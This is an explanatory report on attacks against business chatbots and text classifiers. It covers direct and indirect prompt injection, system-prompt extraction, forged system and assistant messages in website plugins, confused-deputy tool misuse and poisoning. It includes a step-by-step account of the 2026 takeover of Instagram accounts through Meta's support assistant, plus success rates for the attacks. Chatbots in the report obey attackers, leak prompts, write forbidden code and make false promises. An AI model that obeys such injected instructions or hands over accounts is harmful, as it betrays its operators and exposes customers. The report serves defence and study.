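# Security risks of chatbots and sentiment-analysis models in sensitive business operations

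## How business chatbots and text classifiers work, and where attackers reach them

An assistant, or chatbot, is a program that uses a language model to answer people in ordinary language. A language model is software that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a given text continues. Companies, banks and public bodies put assistants on their websites and in their apps to handle questions that used to go to a call centre. Some assistants only answer questions, while others can also act on accounts or records, so that a customer can change an address or reset a password without speaking to staff.

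A text classifier only gives a text a label, such as "urgent complaint", or a score. A sentiment-analysis model is a text classifier that scores how positive or negative a text is. Businesses use these scores to sort incoming messages, decide which complaints go first and, in finance, trade on the news.

Chatbots and text classifiers both process text from strangers, and the business is responsible for what they produce. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2023) warned banks that a chatbot must comply with the same federal consumer laws as the process it replaces, and that a bad one could break those laws and harm customers.

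### One message through an assistant

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that her parcel has not arrived and asks for a replacement to be sent to her office. The shop's software adds a lot of other text before her message, then sends it all to the model.

The system prompt comes first and holds the operator's standing instructions, such as what the assistant may discuss, what tone to take and when to offer a refund. The software sends it to the model with each conversation, and only the operator's staff write it. However, nothing forces the model to follow these instructions. Nik Kale of the Coalition for Secure AI, speaking in CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), compared a system prompt to a velvet rope, which stops only people willing to be stopped. A persistent customer can also often get the model to repeat its system prompt, including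 any password in it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that ranks the main security risks of language-model applications, revised its list in August 2026 (OWASP (2026)). The new edition covers leaks of all hidden text the model receives, including descriptions of its tools. Designers should assume that outsiders can discover all of this text, according to passages quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary.

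Next, the software adds the conversation so far, which it must resend each time because a language model retains nothing from one reply to the next. The customer wrote half of that conversation, and over several turns she can build up a false premise, such as that a colleague has already approved her refund. If the shop's software accepts the history from her browser instead of keeping its own copy, she can forge the assistant's turns too. Some assistants also save notes between sessions, and an instruction planted in those notes affects every later conversation that draws on them.

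Then the software fetches documents or records that seem relevant and adds them to what the model reads. This step, called retrieval, brings in text from more authors than any other step. Staff wrote the help pages, but product reviews, delivery notes, emails and support tickets come from outside. Any text the model reads that an outsider could have written is untrusted text. Even if the customer in the example is honest, an attacker may have already left a sentence for the model in a review of the product she bought. A poorly designed search can also fetch someone else's record.

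The model receives all this as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces its answer by predicting one token after another. Nobody changes the model itself at this stage, although people who supplied its training text could have influenced it earlier. The model may follow the wrong instruction, or it may give a wrong answer even without an attacker. Fast Company recounts that Air Canada's chatbot led a customer to buy full-price tickets in the expectation of a later partial refund that did not exist, and that a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the bot was a separate legal entity.

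If the answer requires an action, the model makes a tool call. A tool is a function available to the model, such as an order lookup. The model writes a short structured text that names the function and fills in its inputs, such as an order number and a delivery address, and ordinary software then runs the function. The inputs come from the customer and the retrieved documents, so outsiders can influence them. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for assistants with more functions, permissions or independence than the job needs. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list.

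The reply then appears in the customer's browser. If the web page treats it as code rather than plain text, whoever steered the model can run a script on the customer's machine. According to CX Today, a flaw in a chatbot named Lena exposed session cookies (the small files that keep a person logged in) because the system failed to check text on its way in and out. A reply can also leak confidential data through a link to a picture, because some programs load the picture automatically and its address can carry the data to an attacker's server.

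Last, the software stores a log of each conversation, including any card numbers, diagnoses and family troubles that customers type. Security staff want complete logs because an attacker usually needs several tries, and the failed ones give early warning. But a complete log is also worth stealing, and text an attacker plants in a conversation can remain in the log until an employee opens it or a second model summarises it.

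### One complaint through a sentiment-analysis model

A bank customer writes that the bank has charged her twice and that this is her third letter. The bank's sentiment-analysis model has learned from thousands of old messages which people labelled negative, neutral or positive. For the new message it produces a probability for each label, and the three add up to 1. A simple way of folding them into one score is

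score = P(positive) − P(negative),

which runs from −1 to 1. If the model gives this letter 0.85 for negative and 0.05 for positive, the score is −0.80. The bank has set a threshold at −0.60. Anything below it goes to a senior complaints handler within the hour, and the rest waits two days.

Customers write the text that the model scores, and their wording changes the score even when the facts stay the same. A customer who politely reports losing her savings to fraud might score −0.30 and wait, while someone with a trivial complaint who has learned that angry wording gets a faster response reaches the senior handler without breaking into any system. The training data consists of earlier customers' messages and the labels people gave them. An attacker who can add to this data can plant examples that make the trained model misbehave, which is called poisoning.

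Only the bank's staff set the threshold, but they have to trade missed emergencies against false alarms. In a hypothetical day of 5,000 messages, 100 are urgent, and the threshold catches 90 of those while also flagging 5% of the other 4,900. The senior handlers then receive 335 messages, of which 245 are false alarms, and they can keep up if they can read 400 a day. If an attacker sends 500 furious messages from throwaway accounts and all of them are flagged, the handlers receive 835, more than twice what they can read, with the 90 urgent messages mixed in. Any system has this weakness if its scores trigger actions and the public can submit input for free.

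Whether an outsider can give such a model orders depends on how the business built it. A conventional classifier can only return scores, so it scores a command hidden in a letter like any other text. Many businesses now take the shortcut of asking a general language model to do the scoring, and a language model can follow commands. David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's system of this kind in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. The recruiter asks the model to score each CV against the job requirements, and a candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it.

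The candidate's trick is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect because the attacker planted the text in something the model reads. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model himself. A visitor to a California Chevrolet dealership's website did this in late 2023. He told the sales bot to agree with whatever he wrote and got it to accept one dollar for a $76,000 car. The dealership did not honour the deal, according to CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026). Classifiers of either build remain vulnerable to information injection, in which false but ordinary-looking content passes as evidence. This is mainly a danger for systems that trade on news.

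### Why the model cannot tell instructions from data

Programmers have seen a similar attack before, called SQL injection, and many assume that the same fix will work again. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website inserts whatever a visitor types in the surname box directly into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can then change what the command does and, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains, steal or destroy the site's data.

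Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the database a fixed query with a placeholder for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database engine determines what the query will do before it receives the surname, so it can treat the surname only as a value to look up, whatever characters it contains. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare.

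A language model has no built-in separation between the operator's instruction and the candidate's CV. Both arrive in the same sequence, and the model processes all of it to predict the next token. Developers label each stretch of text as system prompt, user message or tool output, and train models to obey some labels over others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much those labels affect the way models represent text internally. They trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate which role it has assigned to each token. When they relabelled real users' messages as tool output, the probes still rated the text between 76 and 88% "user" on average in four models. These models treat text that sounds like a user's as user text, largely regardless of its label.

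Attacks succeeded more often when the probes found more confusion. In 1,000 attempts to make a model with tools send out a secret file while it summarised a web page, the success rate was 2% where the probes found the least confusion and 70% where they found the most. A separate experiment shows why a vendor's good test score can mislead. Plain planted commands nearly always failed (0 to 2% success, with one model at 26%), but when the researchers made the same command look like text from a more trusted source, it succeeded 56 to 70% of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist attacks they recognise from training and do not really keep track of who wrote what. They probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the internal measurements may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

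David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, because the lack of a boundary between instructions and data is inherent in the technology. Ye and colleagues treat it as a fault in how present models represent roles, which better training or design might fix. The disagreement hardly matters to a bank choosing a system now, since neither side can point to a model that maintains the boundary.

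### The confused deputy

David C prefers to compare the problem to another old one, the confused deputy. This is a program with more authority than its user, tricked into using that authority for the user. The shop's assistant, for example, has an order-lookup tool that connects to the database with the shop's own credentials and can open any order. Suppose Anna logs in, gives the order number of her neighbour Ben and claims that the order is hers. The model passes the number to the tool, the database receives a request from the shop's own software, and Anna gets Ben's address, which the assistant was allowed to see but she was not.

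The remedy is an authorisation check, which is ordinary code that tests whether this person may do this action. Before the tool returns anything, the code compares the order's owner with the logged-in account. The order belongs to Ben and Anna is logged in, so the code refuses the request. It doesn't take the conversation into account, so Anna can't persuade it. A sentence in the system prompt that forbids the assistant to discuss other people's orders doesn't give the same protection, because the model has to apply it and Anna can argue with the model. The location of the check also matters in the case of the Instagram accounts that attackers took over through Meta's support assistant in 2026.

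An attacker can still get past an authorisation check by using the victim's own permissions. If Anna's assistant reads an attacker's email and follows a planted instruction to forward her files, the check allows it because Anna is permitted to forward her files. David C therefore judges the risk of a model that takes in outsiders' text and can call tools by the worst that could happen if the attacker had those tools directly.

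### What gets hurt

Some of these failures harm the people the business serves, who lose an account or money, or act on a false promise as Air Canada's customer did. Others expose confidential data, such as Ben's address or the company's own files. Others corrupt a decision, so the wrong candidate gets the interview or the fraud victim waits two days. Corrupted decisions are the hardest to notice because nothing goes missing and the output looks like any other score. A single attack can do more than one kind of damage, but it is useful to distinguish the kinds because they need different fixes. For example, an authorisation check protects Ben's address but not the CV scores.

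Freeloading, where people use a company's assistant as a free general-purpose model, fits none of these headings because it costs only the operator. Kale told CIO that a question about an order takes 200 to 300 tokens, while a programming task takes 2,000 or more. In the same article, Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner doubted that this would be a serious expense, because most large organisations pay a flat rate or run their own models.

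### How good is the evidence?

Reports of attacks on assistants fall into three grades of evidence. In a laboratory test, such as the one by Ye and colleagues, researchers attack a model or system that they have set up themselves. These tests measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, under known conditions, but a real product may have more or fewer checks than the test setting. A researcher's demonstration on a live system proves that a real product had the security hole on that day, but not that anyone else found it. Use by criminals is the strongest evidence because it shows that the attack is profitable, though victims rarely learn how many other attempts failed.

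In voting for OWASP's 2026 list, practitioners ranked prompt injection the greatest risk for the third year in a row. OWASP also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and prompt injection would have missed the top ten on that record alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's explanation that teams defend heavily against prompt injection, so fewer clean cases reach a database. That may be right, but the low count could also mean that criminals still had easier ways in or that companies never noticed the attacks. Vulnerability databases also mostly collect flaws in software products, so an assistant that one bank set up for itself might never appear there. The final ranking gives the vote three-quarters of the weight, so it reflects practitioners' concerns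 more than recorded incidents.

A viral screenshot is weaker evidence than any of these grades. In March 2026 a LinkedIn post showed Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-service bot, answering programming questions. The man who posted it runs Docket, which CX Foundation lists as a supplier of tools for testing such bots. CX Foundation treated the post as true and said Chipotle had fixed the fault. Chipotle's spokeswoman then told CIO that the image was doctored and that "Pepper neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code". She did not answer follow-up questions about what Pepper does use, the apparent original poster did not reply either, and CIO called the claim unconfirmed. CIO's reporters did get Amazon's shopping assistant to go off-topic, so the Amazon case counts as a demonstration on a live system.

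A nearly identical story about McDonald's followed within weeks. Writing for a security vendor, Pignati (2026) presented it as fact in *McDonald's Chatbot* and cited Chipotle as another case of the same weakness. Fast Company found that the Instagram posts all used the same image, and a source familiar with the matter said that an internal investigation had found no evidence and that the screenshots were believed to be fraudulent. This denial is also weak because the source is unnamed. But the evidence for the McDonald's claim includes no repeatable test, so this report gives it no grade.

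The claim that Chipotle's chatbot, Pepper, could write code now looks better supported than the company's denial. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that in early June two developers went further than the screenshots. One worked out the protocol behind Pepper's chat window, and the other connected Pepper to an open-source coding program and published the result. The project's description, quoted in Downes (2026), *ChipotlAI-Max*, identifies the engine behind Pepper as Amelia, a commercial conversation system. Chipotle then changed its product to shut the project out. Gizmodo reports no test of its own, and none of this authenticates the March image, but a company has little reason to block a coding service that its bot could not provide. If Pepper did write code, the project was a demonstration on a live system by people who wanted a joke and free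 computing.

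## Meta's support assistant and the takeover of Instagram accounts, 2026

In spring 2026, attackers used Meta's support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. Meta confirmed the abuse in letters to US state attorneys general, so the case counts as use by criminals, the strongest of the three grades of evidence.

### From launch to shutdown

Meta announced a test of the assistant in December 2025 in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), where it also said its systems had become better at recognising a user's usual device and familiar locations. It released the assistant generally on 19 March 2026. In its launch post, Meta (2026) promised replies typically in under five seconds and listed password resets among the tasks the assistant could complete from start to finish. Most of these functions came to Facebook first, with Instagram to follow. But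 Meta also began offering the assistant to people who could not log in to either service, in "select cases" in the US and Canada. These people are the hardest to serve safely because they cannot prove their identity by logging in.

The abuse began around 17 April, the breach date in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), though it may have started earlier. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that Telegram users had discussed the weakness since March, but this does not show that anyone was using it then.

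On 31 May, instructions for the attack spread across several Telegram channels, including a video from pro-Iranian hackers, according to Krebs on Security (2026). That weekend, intruders posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first press report, also listed the cosmetics chain Sephora among the victims. Some attackers wanted money from short usernames, which sell for high prices. The hackers behind the video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total. Meta agrees that the White House account was hacked but disputes that the hackers used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

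Meta discovered the abuse on 31 May, the day the instructions spread and 44 days after the date in Maine's listing. It described its response in *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general. The letter calls the faulty system "High Touch Support" and never uses the assistant's public name, but it describes an AI-assisted tool for locked-out Instagram users, which fits the March announcement. Meta switched the tool off the day it discovered the abuse and cancelled all the reset links issued through the faulty route. It also added a security check that required users to prove their identity before they could use any account that might be affected.

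Press reports disagree about when the problem ended. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone announced on 1 June that the company had resolved it. Business Today's *Instagram sends urgent warnings to users after Meta AI hack attempts* (2026) reports that the next day more users said they had lost their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the trick still worked. Android Authority asked Meta whether the hack was still active.

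The letter's date, 31 May, can be right even if all those users were telling the truth. An owner may notice a theft days later, and an attacker who had already set a new password did not need the tool again. Meta's security check also locked people out, and Stone said the company was still restoring access. The Telegram claims are weak evidence because people in the same channels were selling stolen names and had a reason to appear able to get more. Still, Meta is the only source for the 31 May date.

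"Fixed" was also too strong a word, because Meta had closed the route at the end of May without repairing the check. On 5 June it wrote that it "will fix" the check before relaunching the tool. In September 2026, its undated product page, *Customer support*, still advertised password resets but gave no indication of whether High Touch Support was back in service.

### How many accounts

Maine's listing gives a total of 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. The letter to Nebraska reports 37 in that state. According to the letter, Meta counted a user if someone had reset the password through the tool, the account had no two-factor authentication (a second proof at login, such as a code sent to a phone) and an unauthorised person had probably got in.

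Meta calls the result an upper bound because some of these people may have been the real owners, using the tool as intended. An owner who had lost access to an old mailbox and supplied a new address would look much like an attacker in the records. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security, 2026), which first reported the count, gave it as "at least 20,225". *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (The Decoder, 2026) used both "at least" and "upper bound" for the same number. The letter supports only "upper bound". However, Meta has not published the test it used to judge that an intruder had probably got in, and the count would leave out any theft the test missed.

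ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) places all the victims in the United States. Maine's listing does not, and the state figures make it unlikely. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the US population, so if all 20,225 victims lived in the country and were evenly spread, the two states would have had about 200 victims, but they had 67. This rough calculation suggests that most of the victims lived outside the United States.

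Anyone who got into an account could read the owner's private messages, contact details and date of birth, and reach linked accounts. Meta said it did not know what, if anything, the intruders had looked at. It sent warning emails in the first days of June, but its formal notices to users were not due until 19 June, nearly three weeks after the discovery.

### The missing check

*Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) describes a video of the whole takeover. The attacker first used a VPN, which makes an internet connection seem to come from somewhere else, to appear near the victim's home. He then started a password reset for the victim's account, chose to chat with the assistant and asked it to link his own email address to the account. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. When he typed the code into the chat, a button for resetting the password appeared.

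The code proved only that the attacker could read mail at an address he had supplied a minute earlier, although it made the process look like a proper identity check. The software never verified that the address belonged to the account.

The location check was no substitute, because a VPN lets an attacker choose his apparent location. In its March post, Meta described an AI system that stopped a takeover after detecting a new location, a changed password and profile edits. An attacker who appears to be in the victim's home town avoids the new-location warning.

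Suppose a stranger tries to take over Anna's account, and ordinary code sends the reset only to the address on file. The table compares this process with the one the attackers used.

| Step | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger asks for a reset and gives his own address | The model passes the account name and his address to the reset software | The model can pass only the account name |
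| The software picks the destination | It uses the stranger's address | It looks up Anna's address in the account record |
| The code goes out | The stranger receives it | Anna receives it and learns that someone is trying to get in |
| The stranger returns to the chat | He enters the code and sets a new password | He has no code, so the password stays the same |

In the right-hand column, the code goes to Anna even if the stranger convinces the model that he is her. A commenter on Schneier's post proposed the same rule and added that the model should never handle the reset codes itself. Under Meta's planned repair, the tool would still accept an address from the user, but the software would compare it with the account record before starting a reset. This gives the same protection if every route to a reset includes the comparison. The version in the table is harder to get wrong because it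 takes no address from the user, so programmers don't have to remember to check one.

Either version fails if the attacker can first change the address on file. Press accounts say that the assistant linked the new address to the account, while Meta's letter says only that the system sent a reset link to an address that did not belong to the account. The difference affects the fix, because if the assistant can add an address on request, a reset link sent to the attacker's newly added address passes the check. Meta's product page lists changing contact information among the assistant's functions, so that action needs an authorisation check at least as strict as the one on resets.

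The check also doesn't help an honest user who has lost both her password and her old mailbox, though relinking a lost address was one of the jobs Meta apparently wanted the tool to do. She needs another kind of proof, such as the optional selfie video Meta already offers for recovery. A company could also send a warning to the old address and wait a few days before making the change, to give the real owner time to object. This would be slower, and some honest users would give up. The check in the table also wouldn't stop an attacker who has broken into Anna's mailbox.

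### Did two-factor authentication help?

Engadget, citing security researchers, reported that the attackers could take over even accounts protected by two-factor authentication. IBTimes UK's *'The Chatbot Asked No Questions'* (2026) reported that researchers disagreed about this. Meta wrote in its letter that an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not switched on two-factor authentication. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video also said that their method failed against every account that had it.

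Meta and the attackers had little reason to agree on a false account, and their version also explains how the contrary reports could have arisen. The tool changed the password before the second factor was required, so an owner with two-factor authentication could find that her password no longer worked and conclude that someone had taken her account, even though the intruder had not got past the login page. Some researchers probably saw this, though nobody has shown it case by case. Meta's count can't show whether any accounts with two-factor authentication were taken over, because it excluded them from the start.

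### Prompt injection or a software bug?

Much of the coverage attributed the takeovers to persuasion. The Miami Herald's *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), a Reuters analysis, describes attackers who "talk" the chatbot into giving them access. Aiden Sinnott, a threat researcher at the security firm Sophos, called the incident a form of prompt injection, according to bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of The Guardian's coverage. Meta instead wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that a bug in "a separate code path" had left the email address unverified.

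Sinnott is right in the sense that the model followed an attacker's instruction. But the attacker asked for the service the tool existed to provide, in words a real customer might use, without hiding or overriding anything. Simon Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection and faulted Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that could hand over an account in one go.

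A missing authorisation check explains the takeovers better than any weakness in how the model handles language. If someone gives the assistant Anna's username, claims to have lost the old mailbox and supplies a new address, the message is the same one Anna would write if it were true. Even a model that nobody could trick would have to guess whether it came from Anna or a thief. The information that could settle the matter is in the account record, which ordinary code can read without a model. Without that check, the assistant is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

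Meta's wording still deserves some suspicion, because a bug in one code path sounds smaller and easier to fix than an assistant that the company should not have trusted with passwords, and Meta has not published the code. Its promise to fix "the authentication check" suggests that a check existed and failed. But the designers may have expected the model to judge who was asking, in which case "functioned as intended" would be an odd defence. Outsiders can't tell which is true, but in either case the software let a stranger's request reach the reset function without confirming that the stranger owned the account.

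The two explanations lead to different repairs. If the trouble is persuasion, Meta should train the model to refuse suspicious requests or add a filter that looks for them. Both lower the attack success rate without bringing it to zero. Suppose that the improved model refuses 99 of every 100 fraudulent requests, and that an attacker can try as often as he likes. If the attempts are independent, his chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

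1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or nearly two in three. He could also try once on each of 20,000 accounts and expect to get about 200. A stricter model would turn away more honest users as well, since their requests look the same. If the trouble is a missing comparison, a correct comparison refuses every address that does not match, on the first try and on the ten-thousandth.

After Meta announced a fix, the security expert Bruce Schneier expected that the company had blocked this one trick, but thought that many others remained and that nobody could block them as a class. He concluded that chatbots built on language models were not trustworthy enough for this job. He is right about any decision that Meta leaves to the model. For password resets his conclusion goes too far, because a company can let the model explain the process and start a request without letting it decide the outcome. His warning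 applies more strongly to the user who has lost access to her email, because no simple comparison can settle her case and someone has to weigh the evidence.

### Would a person have done better?

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that attackers deceive human support staff in the same way, and that AI bots help just as readily. The Next Web wrote, by contrast, that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity before changing the address. Neither offered figures. The Next Web's article weakens its claim by listing the bribery of telecom insiders among the older ways of stealing valuable usernames. These insiders help a thief move the victim's phone number to his own SIM card, so that he receives her login codes.

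Accounts at Meta were being stolen before the assistant existed, and Instagram's earlier support was not especially safe either. Facebook users who sued Meta over hacked accounts alleged in their *Class Action Complaint* (2024) that hacking rose sharply after the company laid off support staff in late 2022 and early 2023. They cited a letter in which state attorneys general reported that takeover complaints had risen by 270% to 740% in one year. This is the plaintiffs' argument, and the figures count complaints rather than actual takeovers.

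Goldin's comparison is fair but leaves out scale. Meta's upper bound averages about 460 accounts a day over the 44 days. If each call took twenty minutes, that many fraudulent resets would fill the working day of 19 human agents. Some of them would probably notice that strangers kept asking to attach new addresses to accounts with short names. The assistant answered in seconds at any hour, and a method that worked once worked again for anyone who copied it from a video. However, a software company can fix such a flaw everywhere in one day, as Meta did, whereas retraining a call centre takes much longer.

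Employees can be deceived too, which is a reason to put the authorisation check in the system that both they and the assistant use, rather than to accept an assistant that can be deceived. If that system sends resets only to the address on file, a caller with a moving story cannot get either one to send a reset elsewhere.

Human staff are still useful after an account is stolen. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human being. Their complaints might have alerted Meta before the Telegram video did if staff had been reading them. The newsletter this week in security noted that Meta had recently laid off thousands of employees, but no evidence connects the layoffs to the missing check.

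### Lawsuits and regulators

The letters to the attorneys general are notifications of a data breach, not findings against Meta. By early October 2026, no lawsuit over the Instagram flaw had come to light, nor had any inquiry by Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises Meta under EU privacy law. This is weak evidence that there is no inquiry, since regulators can work on a case for months before they announce it. ClassActionU (2026), a legal-marketing site, advertised an "investigation" of the breach, but law firms use such notices to find clients, so it doesn't indicate that anyone has sued.

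The closest precedent is an older case over hacked Facebook accounts. In January 2026, Judge William Orrick of the federal court in Northern California dismissed all the users' claims but let them file an amended complaint. The users had not identified a promise in Meta's terms of service that the company had broken, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026). Mealey's *Hacked Facebook Account Plaintiffs Don’t Plead Meta Broke A Promise, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that injury could be inferred, but the users had not directly pleaded a breach of contract.

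Instagram users who sued over the 2026 flaw would have a stronger factual case, because Meta has admitted in writing that its system did not properly verify the email address. If they brought the same kind of claim, they would still have to identify a promise in the contract that Meta broke. Meta's product page advertises that the assistant can "reset your password securely", but advertising is not necessarily part of the contract.

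## Website chatbots that can be turned on visitors and staff

Meta built its own software around its assistant, but a small shop usually installs a chatbot plugin. This add-on puts a chat window on the shop's website and passes visitors' messages to a language model from a supplier such as OpenAI. The shop's owner writes the system prompt. The plugin's programmers decide how messages travel and how much authority each one has, so their mistakes affect every site that uses the plugin.

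*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 website chatbot plugins and found two mistakes that a site owner would rarely notice. Eight plugins accept a conversation history that the visitor has rewritten. Fifteen collect text from the shop's pages for the chatbot to use, but don't separate the owner's descriptions from customers' reviews.

### How many sites, and what the researchers tested on them

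Seven of the plugins run only on WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, and ten run on any site. Kaya and colleagues left out Zendesk, Intercom and other products for larger companies because they considered them generally less prone to these faults. A bank that uses one of those products therefore can't estimate its own risk from this study.

Each plugin leaves a recognisable trace in the HTML, the code a browser uses to display a web page. The researchers searched for these traces in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that covered 38.3 million domains, and found 10,417 sites using the plugins. By April 2025 the number had grown by about two-thirds, to 17,474. Most of the sites are small, but the original list includes local governments, universities and international airports, and 171 of its sites ranked among the 100,000 most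 popular on the web.

Many sites with a trace of a chatbot in their HTML have no working chatbot. The researchers visited 200 randomly chosen sites and found 195 online, 180 with the trace still present, 162 with a visible chat window and 125 with a chatbot that answered. If that last share (62.5%) holds for the whole list, about 6,500 of the 10,417 sites had a working chatbot, give or take 700. Many of the sites where no chatbot answered were WordPress sites, whose owners pay the model's supplier directly, and 13 had run out of credit. Kaya and colleagues' figure of 8,000 sites for the first flaw also counts installations, whether or not they worked, so fewer chatbots than that were open to attack.

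The researchers found both flaws by installing each plugin on their own WordPress site and reading the traffic between browser and server. They tried forged messages on 300 live sites, but only to make the chatbots reveal their system prompts. They also asked the chatbots of 36 live shops about existing reviews, but planted none. They measured more harmful attacks on a simulated plugin, which they filled with 35 product pages from a real seller of water bottles and connected to 11 commercial models. The system prompt leaks were therefore demonstrated on live sites, but the success rates for misused tools and planted reviews come from the simulation.

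### Message roles

Developers label each message in a conversation with a role. The system role is for the operator's instructions, the user role is for what the visitor types, and the assistant role is for the model's earlier replies. Models that can call tools also have a tool role for what the tools return.

These labels matter because suppliers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy. The training conversations include users trying to override the system message, along with the refusals the model should give. The model learns to give system messages the most authority and to treat commands in a tool's output as untrusted. But this training relies on the labels being correct. Kaya and colleagues point out that an attacker can give his sentence the operator's authority by changing only one token, from "user" to "system". The model has not been trained to question such a message,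 because the system messages in its training examples really did come from the operator.

Ye and colleagues found that how models treat text often depends on how it sounds and little on its label. The plugin experiments show that the label still makes a large difference. Both results can hold if a model uses both the wording and the label, in which case an attacker does best by controlling both.

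### A conversation history that the visitor can forge

Nine of the 17 plugins keep the conversation history on a server or in an open connection. The other eight keep it in the visitor's browser, which sends some or all of it back with every new message. The server doesn't check whether the history has been changed, so a visitor can edit the request to insert a reply that the assistant never gave. With seven of the eight plugins, he can also insert a system message.

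The genuine system prompt remains, but the model receives the forged message as a further instruction from the operator. When the researchers first tested the eight plugins, none showed the forgery in the owner's records. An owner reading the day's conversations would see the usual greeting, even if the attacker had replaced it.

The 300 live sites all used the most popular plugin. A plain request for the system prompt worked on 1% of them, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. Across all methods, the researchers got the system prompt from 219 sites. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the forged role, because the forged messages also contained a pretext about debugging that the plain request lacked. In the simulation, the researchers put the same pretext in an ordinary user message. On the five OpenAI models, this worked in 0 to 12% of runs, depending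 on the system prompt, while a forged system message worked in 54 to 60%. For those models, at least, the forged role explains most of the difference.

About three-quarters of the leaked system prompts were close copies of templates that the plugin's supplier or others had published, and nearly a third were exact copies. The leak can still help an attacker, who can privately test attacks on a copy of the chatbot until one works.

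In another test, the researchers asked the simulated sales assistant to write a short computer program, as an example of freeloading and of any other task the owner has ruled out. They used three system prompts modelled on the ones they had collected. The first told the assistant to sell bottles, the second also forbade unrelated tasks, and the third named coding among the forbidden tasks. The table shows how often each kind of message got the assistant to write the program.

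| System prompt | Forged system message (5 OpenAI models) | Forged assistant message (all 11 models) | Ordinary user message (all 11 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a role only | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| Forbids unrelated tasks | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Also names coding | 24% | 15% | 0% |

The first column covers only OpenAI's models because Anthropic's and Google's accept just one system message, so a plugin that sent a second would normally get an error. Kaya and colleagues summarise the success rate for forbidden tasks as 25 to 100% when an attacker could write in a privileged role and 0 to 25% otherwise, although some averages for forged assistant messages are below 25%. They put the overall gain from forging at 3 to 8 times.

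All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers used simple attacks not adapted to each model. Newer models may resist these particular wordings better, but a determined attacker would find better wordings. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often attacks would succeed on a site in late 2026. The comparison between columns is more likely to still hold, because it depends on how suppliers train their models to use roles. Small sites also don't always move to newer models, and two of the broken chatbots in the spot check had failed because their model had been retired.

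### What stricter system prompts stopped

A strict system prompt worked well against visitors who could only send ordinary user messages. When it forbade unrelated tasks, none of the 110 such messages in the coding test succeeded. It also helped against forged messages, but less reliably. Even when the prompt explicitly forbade coding, one OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the program in all ten runs after a forged system message, while three others never did.

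Stricter system prompts did not protect the chatbot's tools. The chatbot in this test could use a tool to post a notice in the staff's Slack, a workplace chat service, whenever a visitor mentioned certain topics. The attacker tried to make it post his own web address in a channel that the whole company reads, where employees might trust the link and click it. Ordinary user messages succeeded in 37 or 38% of runs under all three system prompts. Forged assistant messages succeeded more often under the stricter prompts, with the success rate rising from 48% to 71%. The researchers do not explain the increase.

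Results varied widely between suppliers around the 37% average. Ordinary messages almost never worked on OpenAI's models and always worked on Google's three. They also worked every time on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, but almost never on Anthropic's two larger models. Anthropic's models were better than Google's at keeping their system prompts secret, and OpenAI's were the best at protecting the tool, so the safest model depends on which attack the owner is most worried about.

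The strict prompts probably failed because they forbid tasks outside the chatbot's job, and sending notices is part of its job. Meta's assistant had a similar problem, since the attackers asked it for a service it was built to provide. The plugin let the model fill in each notice's channel name and topic. As a similar fix, ordinary code could send every notice to the channel the owner chose and accept only topics on the owner's list, so the attacker's web address would never reach the staff.

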